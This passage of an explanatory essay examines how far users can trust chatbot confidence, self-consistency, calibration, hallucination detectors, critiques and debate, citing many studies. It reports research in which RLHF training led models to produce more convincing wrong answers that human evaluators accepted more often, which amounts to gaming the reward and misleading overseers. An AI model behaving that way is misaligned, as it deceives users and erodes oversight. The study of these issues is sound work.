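3. Put answers with the same meaning in one group, and let $p_i$ be the share of the samples in group $i$.
4. Compute $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$.

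Suppose someone asks ten times in which year Fry, the headmaster from the Winterbottom biography, became Dean of Lincoln. Six replies say 1910, three say 1909 and one says 1912. Then

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90,$$

in units called nats. Ten different answers would give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, and ten identical ones would give 0.

Now suppose all ten replies say 1909, which is wrong. The entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten said 1910. Any score that depends only on how much the answers differ will be the same in both cases. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such mistakes self-consistent errors, and counts an error as one only if fifteen further samples all match the original wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to errors that are arbitrary and change from sample to sample.

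How often a model repeats the same wrong answer to an unfamiliar question probably depends on the kind of question. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and guesses evenly among 365 dates, the chance that five guesses agree is about one in 18 billion. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, should work well in that case. But models don't guess evenly, and if a model gives one wrong date 90% of the time, all five samples will show that date 59% of the time. Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers, may make this worse. Xie and colleagues argue that it concentrates probability on a few outputs, so repeated samples differ less. Questions that need reasoning are worse still, because a model that starts from the same wrong assumption each time can keep reaching the same wrong answer.

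Errors in retrieved text can also make a model confidently wrong. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had another model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors. They then sampled fifteen answers to each question from three open models. With the altered passages, the models were often wrong in all or nearly all of the fifteen samples. They gave wrong answers even to questions they had mostly got right without any passage, and their token-level uncertainty stayed low. Similarly, if someone asks a question five times with web search on and every search finds the same mistaken page, the answers will probably agree.

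### Does confidence fall along with accuracy?

Models are less accurate on facts that appear rarely in their training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) showed this by counting the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For BLOOM, a large open model of the time, accuracy rose from about 25% on questions with around ten such documents to over 55% on questions with around 10,000. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2024) used similarity instead of counts. It estimated the density of training data similar to a test question, and found that this density helped predict how well the model did.

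The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones get many more rare facts right. But in the 2026 tests on sports leagues described earlier, accuracy still fell as coverage decreased. The drop in accuracy would matter less if confidence fell at the same rate, because users would know when to use another source.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 confidence signals on four tasks and three small, older open models. On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, most signals did a moderate or good job of detecting hallucinations. On a task where the model had to stick to a supplied document, their performance was much closer to chance. For one Llama model on that task, response length was the best predictor of unsupported claims, with an AUROC of 0.75.

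The ranking of the signals also changed with the task. Rankings for different tasks agreed at only 0.09 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The best signal on familiar questions therefore may not be the best on unfamiliar ones, even with the same model.

Some of the 46 signals measure how far the activations for a question or answer lie from those of a reference set. Two of the three main signals of this type were among the worst five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, even though they seem to test directly for unfamiliarity. An unfamiliar question can still get an ordinary-looking answer. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated answers need not look unusual, since the same model also produces the ordinary ones.

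### Calibration on frontier questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that specialists in many fields wrote to be hard for AI models. Models also report their confidence in each answer. The exam's calibration error is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues noted that most models tested on it had calibration errors above 70%.

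Some of that error came from the exam itself. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked every question and accepted only 668 as they stood. They corrected 1,143 and left 689 as doubtful. A model that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and the corrections lowered the calibration error of every model for which they report it:

| Model | Accuracy after correction | Calibration error, original exam | Calibration error, corrected exam |
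|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 45 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 56 | 49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29% | 73 | 63 |

A model with 47% accuracy would have a calibration error of 32 if it always claimed about 79% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally accurate, but Gemini's calibration error was 50% larger, so a user can't judge from accuracy alone how far to trust a model's stated confidence. These were leading models in February 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

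The exam may exaggerate overconfidence. Its makers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which lowers accuracy without necessarily lowering confidence. Some of the remaining 689 doubtful questions may also have wrong answer keys. But Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help check the answer keys, so their corrections may lean towards answers that models tend to give. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the questions now are, because most have been public since early 2025. Still, I doubt these problems account for gaps of 30 points or more.

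Newer tests of stated confidence also give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored them on the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Two models beat the human tester, but several did worse than random guessing with suitably low confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers across a wider range of confidence than GPT-5.6 Sol, which put almost all of its answers in the 90–100% band. Sol's stated confidence varies too little to help a user decide which answers to check.

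Even low calibration error wouldn't be enough for users. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

### When the right response is to decline

Models can also signal doubt by declining to answer. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. On the original questions, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time and stated an average confidence of 81%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04. The researchers then replaced the right option in every question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time. Its average confidence fell to 69%, and its ECE rose to 0.60.

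This shows how little good calibration on standard questions can guarantee once the questions change. But the test is somewhat unfair, because the new option, which says there is too little information about the patient, doesn't describe the situation very well. A doctor who saw that the right diagnosis was missing from the list might object to the list instead of choosing that option. A model that picks the closest remaining diagnosis may be following the conventions of multiple-choice exams.

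The researchers also added warnings to the original questions, for example that clinical details might be missing. GPT-5's stated confidence fell only from 81% to 80% under the strongest warning. The researchers count this as a failure, but I think GPT-5's steady confidence is defensible, since the warnings changed nothing about the questions and its accuracy didn't fall.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) found similar results in a broader test of 20 models, using questions from 20 datasets, including some with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and training models to reason made them worse at it, by 24% on average. Models differ a lot in how readily they decline, however, as the sports tests with search off showed. Users can learn much less from the fact that a model answered than from a refusal, especially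 if they don't know how readily that model guesses.

### Forecasts on open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model on the least familiar questions. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. The model then tried to settle them over about three weeks, using tools and web search. The researchers excluded problems that someone had already solved and ones without a clear true-or-false form, which left 87.

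The model's stated chance of settling a conjecture averaged 62%, but it settled only nine of the 87 conjectures, or 10%. It was overconfident in every band. It settled two of the 42 conjectures to which it gave a 50–59% chance and three of the eight at 80–89%, but did not settle the only one at 90%.

The forecasts still had some value as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. The 17 conjectures with a stated chance of 75% or more included four of the nine successes. A mathematician with time for only 17 of the 87 conjectures would have found about two successes by choosing at random.

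For comparison, Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 on ordinary trivia. There is only thin evidence that unfamiliarity makes the level of a model's confidence unreliable but leaves the ranking mostly intact. With nine successes, a standard approximation puts the AUROC on the unfamiliar problems between about 0.52 and 0.91, and the real uncertainty is greater because several of the solved problems were linked and were solved by the same argument. The model also chose the problems itself and kept none that it rated below 50%.

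These numbers are also forecasts of whether the model would find a solution, made before it started work. They don't measure how well its confidence in a finished proof would separate good proofs from bad ones, which is what a user who receives a proof would want to know.

### Do activation classifiers transfer?

If a model's activations contained a general sign of error, a developer could train a classifier on familiar questions and use it to warn users about possible errors on unfamiliar ones. An example from Liang and colleagues makes this seem possible. When they repeatedly sampled a very small model on a mathematics question, its responses agreed on a wrong answer, but its activations still indicated uncertainty. A classifier might therefore catch some of the consistent errors that repeated sampling misses.

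So far, such classifiers have worked poorly on unfamiliar data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested several on Llama models and found that they performed close to chance outside their training data, even when moving between question-answering datasets with a similar structure. Elaborate methods had no clear advantage over simple ones. The classifiers had probably learned features of particular datasets.

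*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that simpler scores based on output confidence beat activation classifiers at detecting hallucinations in every model it tested above 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The classifiers' one advantage is that they can give a warning before the model writes anything.

Other studies are more favourable. Zhou and colleagues report that their classifiers beat direct measures of token uncertainty. Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma's activations to predict which of its own wrong answers it would later reject, with an AUROC of 0.96. But they were predicting the model's judgement of its answers, not whether the answers were right, and both studies used standard benchmark questions. The studies show that activations contain useful information, which is consistent with the finding that classifiers trained on one dataset fail on another.

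Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in One Round*, propose a classifier that needs no access to the chatbot's activations. It passes the question and the finished answer through BERT, a much older and smaller model, and measures how smoothly BERT's activations change from token to token. They write that scores based on token probability become unreliable on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and that their method stays more reliable when the subject changes. They describe their measurement as a stand-in for the chatbot's own computation, but BERT receives only the text. The classifier can therefore detect only patterns in the wording, and a fluent wrong answer to an unfamiliar question may be worded just like a right one.

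All these classifiers need answers that someone has already marked. Like conformal prediction, they depend on the marked questions resembling the new ones.

### A two-step procedure for closed chatbots

*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* proposes a method for people who have only a chat window. The engineer behind it asked four models 640 questions about eight sports leagues. Half were the hard questions described earlier, about a season's total playing time, with web search on. The other half were easy ones about the winning score in a final, with search off. The procedure has two steps:

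1. Turn web search off and ask a simple question on the same topic, one whose answer you can look up. If the model declines, don't use it for this topic.
2. If it answers, turn search on and ask the hard question five times, each time in a new conversation. The less the answers vary, the more accurate they should be.

The chatbot's memory feature must be off as well. When the engineer left it on, answers in separate conversations became artificially consistent.

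The engineer measured accuracy as one minus the relative error, averaged over the five answers, and stability as one minus the ratio of their standard deviation to their mean. Testing four models on eight leagues in two runs gave 64 data points. Stability accounted for 94% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.94$), and stated confidence for only 2%. Gemini 3 Flash stated 90% confidence in one answer that was almost 30% off.

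The five points furthest from the trend all came from the Finnish women's basketball league and the Swedish hockey league, the two with the least web coverage. In four of the five, the answers were more consistent than accurate. One of them was the Finnish case described earlier, in which ChatGPT-5-mini kept overestimating the number of games.

The first step is meant to catch such cases. When the engineer dropped every point where the model had declined the easy question, 52 points remained and $R^2$ rose to 0.995. The engineer developed the procedure on half of the data. On the other half, the trend line predicted average accuracy with an error of at most 3.6 percentage points and about 0.3 points on average.

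These correlations are less impressive than they look, because a single bad answer lowers both measures by construction. Suppose four of the five answers are exactly right and the fifth is too high by a fraction $d$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{d}{5}, \qquad \text{stability} = 1 - \frac{d/\sqrt5}{1 + d/5}.$$

If four of the five answers are correct and the fifth is 10%, 20% or 40% too high, accuracy is 0.98, 0.96 or 0.92, and stability is about 0.96, 0.91 or 0.83. These points lie almost on a straight line, regardless of the topic or the cause of the mistake. Some of the most conspicuous points in the data come from one wrong answer out of five, including two where one National Football League answer included breaks.

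The high $R^2$ therefore mostly reflects that mistakes in this dataset were usually isolated. That is a finding about these models and questions, but it isn't evidence that stability indicates accuracy in general. Stability would be perfect and accuracy low if all five answers were wrong in the same way.

A user needs to know whether the majority answer is right, and average accuracy doesn't quite measure that either. Someone who gets the answers 100, 100, 100, 100 and 140 would not average them and would probably go with 100, but the stability of the answers doesn't show whether 100 is correct.

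The first step is more interesting because it uses information from outside the five answers. Refusals on easy questions do seem to have identified cases where a model could be consistently wrong, but there were only a few such cases, from two leagues. The second half of the data reused the same leagues and questions, and Grok 4.2 Fast was the only new model, so it shows that the pattern repeats but not that it extends to new topics. The step also doesn't help with a model that rarely declines, such as Gemini 3 Flash.

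The engineer calls the work "hypothesis-generating, not hypothesis-confirming" and says the measures suit only numerical answers. The hard questions were also only moderately unfamiliar, because they combined public facts.

### What a low or high reading justifies

A user of a closed chatbot can ask for a stated confidence, ask whether the answer is correct, repeat the question in new conversations, and see whether the model declines an easy question with search off. These checks take little effort, and a low reading on any of them is a good reason not to rely on the answer without other evidence. When Gemma labeled one of its own trivia answers incorrect, the answer was wrong about 84% of the time. Low readings can also have causes other than a wrong answer. For example, answers to a vague question may vary because each one reflects a different interpretation, so it is worth making the question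 more precise before giving up on it.

A high reading justifies much less, and how much depends on the question. If five new conversations with search off give the same date or name, the model probably learned that answer from its training data rather than inventing a new one each time, though the training data may be wrong. With search on, the user should check whether the five answers rest on the same web page, because if they do, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that page. For a question that needs reasoning, agreement may only mean that the model makes the same assumption each time, so asking for the assumptions and intermediate figures and checking them is more useful. In the sports example, that would mean looking up the number of games. Asking a different model may help, but it can make the same mistake.

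I wouldn't read a stated confidence of 90% on an unfamiliar question as a 90% chance of being right. At most, I would use such numbers to decide which of many answers to look at first, and only with a model whose numbers vary. A user who asks a model many similar questions could also record its stated confidence in each answer and later note which answers were right, though this works only if some of the correct answers eventually become known.

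None of this would have helped much with a single question like the one about Winterbottom's view of Fry's cricket, because the model's verdict, which the tester judged wrong, hardly changed between reasoning settings.

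## Can people tell right answers from wrong ones unaided?

People who don't know a subject do only slightly better than chance when they use a chatbot's explanations to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. People who know the subject do better, mainly because they can recall or work out the answer themselves, but wrong advice still often misleads them.

Almost all of this evidence comes from familiar kinds of test questions, many of them public for years. These questions are often unfamiliar to the participant but not to the model. The experiments therefore imitate the reader's situation well, because the participant can't judge the content and has only the text to go on. But they are a poor guide to how often answers are wrong when the question is unfamiliar to the model, or to whether those wrong answers read any differently.

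### Reading an explanation without knowing the subject

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in them. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Participants could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

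With ordinary explanations, participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own confidence, measured by token probabilities, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but readers got very little of it.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, though the experiment may exaggerate this. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence about evenly, and the models got only 50–63% of them right, so even someone with a sensible estimate of a model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants rated wrong answers almost as highly as right ones.

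A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

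Participants trusted an answer less when its wording expressed uncertainty, but in this experiment the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflected that confidence, Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the responses where the two happened to match. In that subset, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved.

Participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most participants knew too little to find a better answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Hedged wording can warn readers not to rely on an answer, but they then need another source to find the right one.

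The benefit of matched wording also depends on the model's confidence predicting whether its answers are right, as it did on these questions. On the altered medical exam questions described earlier, GPT-5 was usually wrong but still confident, so matched wording would have made many wrong answers sound fairly sure.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Counting how many answers a reader judges correctly doesn't show whether the explanations helped. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything judges 90% of its answers correctly but catches no errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. It measures error verifiability, which is how well the explanation given with an answer lets a reader tell whether the answer is right.

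They first have a rater judge each answer without its explanation. This sorts the answers into four cells:

- wrong answers that the rater accepts
- wrong answers that the rater rejects
- right answers that the rater rejects
- right answers that the rater accepts

A rater then judges the answers with their explanations. Let $G$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $c_0$ be 1 if the judgment without the explanation was correct, and $c_j$ be 1 if the judgment with it was correct. The measure is the average share of correct judgments over the four cells:

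$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac14 \sum_{G=0}^{1}\ \sum_{c_0=0}^{1} \Pr(c_j = 1 \mid G,\, c_0).$$

Suppose the same person judges every answer twice, before and after seeing the explanations. If they accept every answer the second time, the cells score 0, 0, 1 and 1, and $v_{\text{bal}}$ is 0.5. If they ignore the explanations and repeat their first judgments, the cells score 0, 1, 0 and 1, and $v_{\text{bal}}$ is again 0.5. It exceeds 0.5 only if the explanations correct mistaken judgments at a higher rate than they overturn correct ones.

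Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on 40 problems at the level of American high-school mathematics competitions. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers with an explanation and eight others without one, with three to four minutes for each and no paper or calculator. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The difference is about four judgments out of 152 in each condition, which is too small to show that explanations do harm, but the result makes a large benefit unlikely for students like these.

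The students were unusually well equipped to check the answers. To enter the study, they had to pass a test that involved judging a model's solutions and finding the faulty steps. The problems may have been new to them, but the mathematics was familiar to them and to the model. The result therefore applies to readers who can nearly solve the problem themselves, and is weak evidence about other readers.

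All the other results in the study come from three small AI models acting as raters. On the same 40 problems, their accuracy rose from 55% without the explanation to 85% with it. This gain overstates the benefit to a weaker rater, because the way the problems were chosen lowered the first figure. The researchers had sorted the problems by the AI raters' answer-only judgments and taken equal numbers from each group, so about half were problems that those raters had misjudged. When the raters could reason before deciding, they reached 85% without any explanation. Their agreement with the students was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

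### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people miss certain errors, this training could reward answers that contain them.

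Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers with the passage in front of them, but they had three minutes for about 5,000 tokens, too little time to read it all. Ten students judged the programs and had ten minutes to run them and write tests.

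| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model fitted to judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model fitted to general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. The comparison covered only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from easy errors disappearing. Before training, arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot, for example because they started by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, the invented evidence was more convincing, and wrong programs often passed the tests that the students wrote.

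In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training. The code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, the model lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

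However, the researchers re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The shortened passages also don't fully explain the earlier results. When the researchers shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about normal RLHF. But its faults make it resemble training on unfamiliar questions, because the model lacked the information to answer and the reward model could not check its answers. Training then produced wrong answers that people accepted more often. A developer might get the same result by training a chatbot on ratings from people who couldn't check its answers to unfamiliar questions.

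Zhu and colleagues looked for a similar effect in two small open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They compared each model before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Tulu's scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, changed as follows:

| Answer | AI rater's judgment without the explanation | Correct judgments with it, before preference training | After |
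|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| Right | Rejects | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Right | Accepts | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Average ($v_{\text{bal}}$) | | 0.854 | 0.823 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all answers more fluent, which removes signs that could have exposed the wrong ones. Across both models and four test sets, raters' scores for judging wrong answers fell in 14 of 16 comparisons, but their scores for judging right answers rose in 14 of 16, and their overall average rose in six of eight. The raters had become more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, which makes errors harder to catch but doesn't mean that the explanations had become less informative overall.

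The errors also changed. Tulu's accuracy on the 200 GSM8K problems rose from 66% to 82%, which cut the errors from 68 to about 36, and the remaining ones may have been subtler. Unlike Wen and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues did not limit the comparison to questions that the model got wrong both times.

They also report that more accurate models tend to have lower error verifiability, but some of those figures rest on very few errors. DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of one set of 200 problems right, so its scores for wrong answers there are based on only three errors. The pattern is better supported on MMLU, where DeepSeek-V3 made roughly 33 errors. The raters wrongly accepted some of these when they saw no explanation, and reading the explanation led them to reject only 5% of the errors they had accepted, compared with 33% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Mistakes in the answer key could account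 for part of the gap, since some of a strong model's supposed errors may be right answers.

### Readers who know the subject

Physicians have more knowledge to check a model's answer against than the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study did, but they don't always benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians chose how to use the model, so some may have failed to recognise good advice and others may never have asked for it.

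Other experiments gave professionals wrong advice on purpose. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate on written cases, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which wrong AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than they were without AI. The same review reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. The last finding matters most for unfamiliar questions, because their answers are usually hard to check.

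*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different levels of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions supposedly from a new AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
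|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop overstates the harm, since right suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. The suggestions were also only ratings, without a chatbot's explanation. Even so, experience clearly gave some protection, but not enough. These radiologists were used to reading mammograms and could compare each suggestion with the image. Expertise probably protects less on a question that is new to everyone, because a specialist has less independent knowledge to compare an answer with.

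In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who said they knew a lot about a topic were no better than others at judging the answers. But few participants said this, and people who think they know a topic well aren't necessarily experts.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how specialists respond to right and wrong advice. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions, saw the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No comparison group reconsidered their answers without seeing the AI's, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering.

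In 171 cases, the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and physicians adopted the right answer in 64% of them. In the 48 cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 65% of the time. These figures imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better to accept all of CORA's answers, although they had no way of knowing that.

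The same behaviour could do harm on unfamiliar questions. Suppose, using invented figures, that physicians alone would get 40 of 100 such questions right, the model would get only 25 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 15 cases the physician would be wrong and the model right, and physicians would gain about 10 right answers by adopting its advice. In 30 cases the physician would be right and the model wrong, and physicians would lose about 11 right answers the same way. Physicians might, however, be more sceptical of advice on unfamiliar questions. The study by Chanda and colleagues can't settle this, because its physicians saw only questions from public benchmarks. It also tested models on case reports published after the training data ended, but without physicians.

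In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised study with 1,298 members of the general public and ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using other sources of their choice. The scenarios were probably much more familiar to the models than to the participants. Poor checking may not be the main cause, since participants also had to describe the case to the chatbot and could leave out important details.

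### Which cues make people doubt a wrong answer?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested several cues with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources. The questions had known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often wrong answers to unfamiliar questions contain visible contradictions.

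Wen and colleagues' evaluators also used contradictions to catch errors, until training made the contradictions rarer. A reader can look for contradictions by asking for several explanations of the same answer, and Zhu and colleagues automated a version of this. Their program compares a response with other responses to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the explanation to point out the doubtful steps, leaving the answer unchanged. On two mathematics test sets, this raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models tested. Rewriting the explanation in numbered steps, in a more formal style or in fewer words lowered $v_{\text{bal}}$ on GSM8K for every model, so better presentation alone doesn't seem to be enough.

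The comparison method did not reliably help with factual questions. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is because two attempts at the same calculation can conflict, whereas factual claims need outside information to check. Like any consistency check, the method also misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

The evidence on hedged wording is mixed. Zhu and colleagues ranked answers by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. If the confidence had been informative, hedging only some answers should have worked best, but in most cases hedging all or none worked best. The improvement was typically below 0.02.

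This seems to conflict with the benefit of matched wording that Steyvers and colleagues found, but the people they tested mostly couldn't judge the answers and so relied heavily on the wording. Zhu and colleagues used AI raters, which could check many of the answers themselves, and found that the confidence of their small models rarely indicated which answers to hedge. Hedging probably helps readers who have little else to judge by, provided that the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which it often does less well on unfamiliar questions.

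Sources can also make overreliance worse. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who were right when CORA was wrong kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. A source may therefore mislead readers who think it supports a wrong answer, though it may help those who see that it doesn't.

Zhu and colleagues' second method adds outside information to factual explanations. One model splits the explanation into separate claims, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether each is correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the first model inserts notes next to the doubtful ones. This raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.03 to 0.09 for all three models on both factual test sets. However, the fact-checker was much stronger than the models that wrote the explanations, and it could be expected to know the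 questions because they were public. The AI raters may also have believed the notes without checking them.

On an unfamiliar question, the fact-checker may know no more than the model that answered. It could still be useful if it correctly marked claims as impossible to verify, since the reader would then know which ones to look up or take to a specialist. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether it can do that when nobody has published the answer.

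## Do critiques, debates and second models help people check?

People who can't judge an AI answer by reading it can ask for an AI critique, a debate between two models, or a second model's opinion. In experiments, such help improved people's judgments most when it gave them evidence they could check, such as a verified quotation. It helped less, or not at all, when people already had the evidence. A second model often makes the same mistakes as the first.

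### Standing in for questions that nobody has settled

Researchers can only measure whether help works if they know the right answers, so they can't use open questions. Instead they ask non-experts to judge answers with AI help, then check those judgments against experts' answers or a text that the non-experts can't see. Ajeya Cotra proposed the general idea in 2021 and called it "sandwiching" because the AI model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

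Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about science-fiction stories of about 6,300 tokens. They chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. Judges saw the question and two possible answers, but not the story. General knowledge didn't help because the stories are fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge started with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer.

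This setup closely imitates the ignorance of someone with an unfamiliar question, but it differs from an open question in three ways. The advisers had read the story, whereas on an open question they may know no more than the judge. They could also quote evidence from the story. Finally, one of the two answers was always right, while a chatbot's answer to an open question and the best-known alternative may both be wrong. The results therefore probably show how these methods perform in favourable conditions.

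### How critiques and debates work

To use a critique, a person gets an answer from one model and asks the same model or another one to list the answer's flaws. The person then checks whether those flaws are real and decides whether to accept the answer. Checking is easiest when the critique is specific. If the answer is a computer program, for example, the critic might supply an input that makes it fail, and the person can run the program on that input.

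William Saunders and colleagues (2022) and Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested whether critiques help people check models' work. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), critiques in these studies helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models, but critics also invented problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced output that was harder to criticise. Improvements in critics may therefore not make better models easier to check.

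Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In a typical version:

1. Two equally capable models each get one of two opposing answers to defend.
2. They write opening arguments without seeing each other's, and can quote evidence.
3. They reply to each other for a few rounds.
4. A person or a weaker model reads the exchange and picks an answer.

Suppose the judge has to decide why the pilot in a story turns her ship back. One debater argues that she was short of fuel and quotes the line "The needle stood a hair above empty." The other argues that her brother had sent her a message, and quotes the next line: "It had stood there since the day she bought the ship." The judge hasn't read the story but can now see that the first quotation was misleading. If the judge had heard only the first debater, they would probably have accepted the fuel explanation.

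Debate works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers test whether the opponent matters by comparing debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. In the original version, the researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

### Debates over a hidden text

In the main experiment by Michael and colleagues, people played every role, and most of the debaters came from a university debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage.

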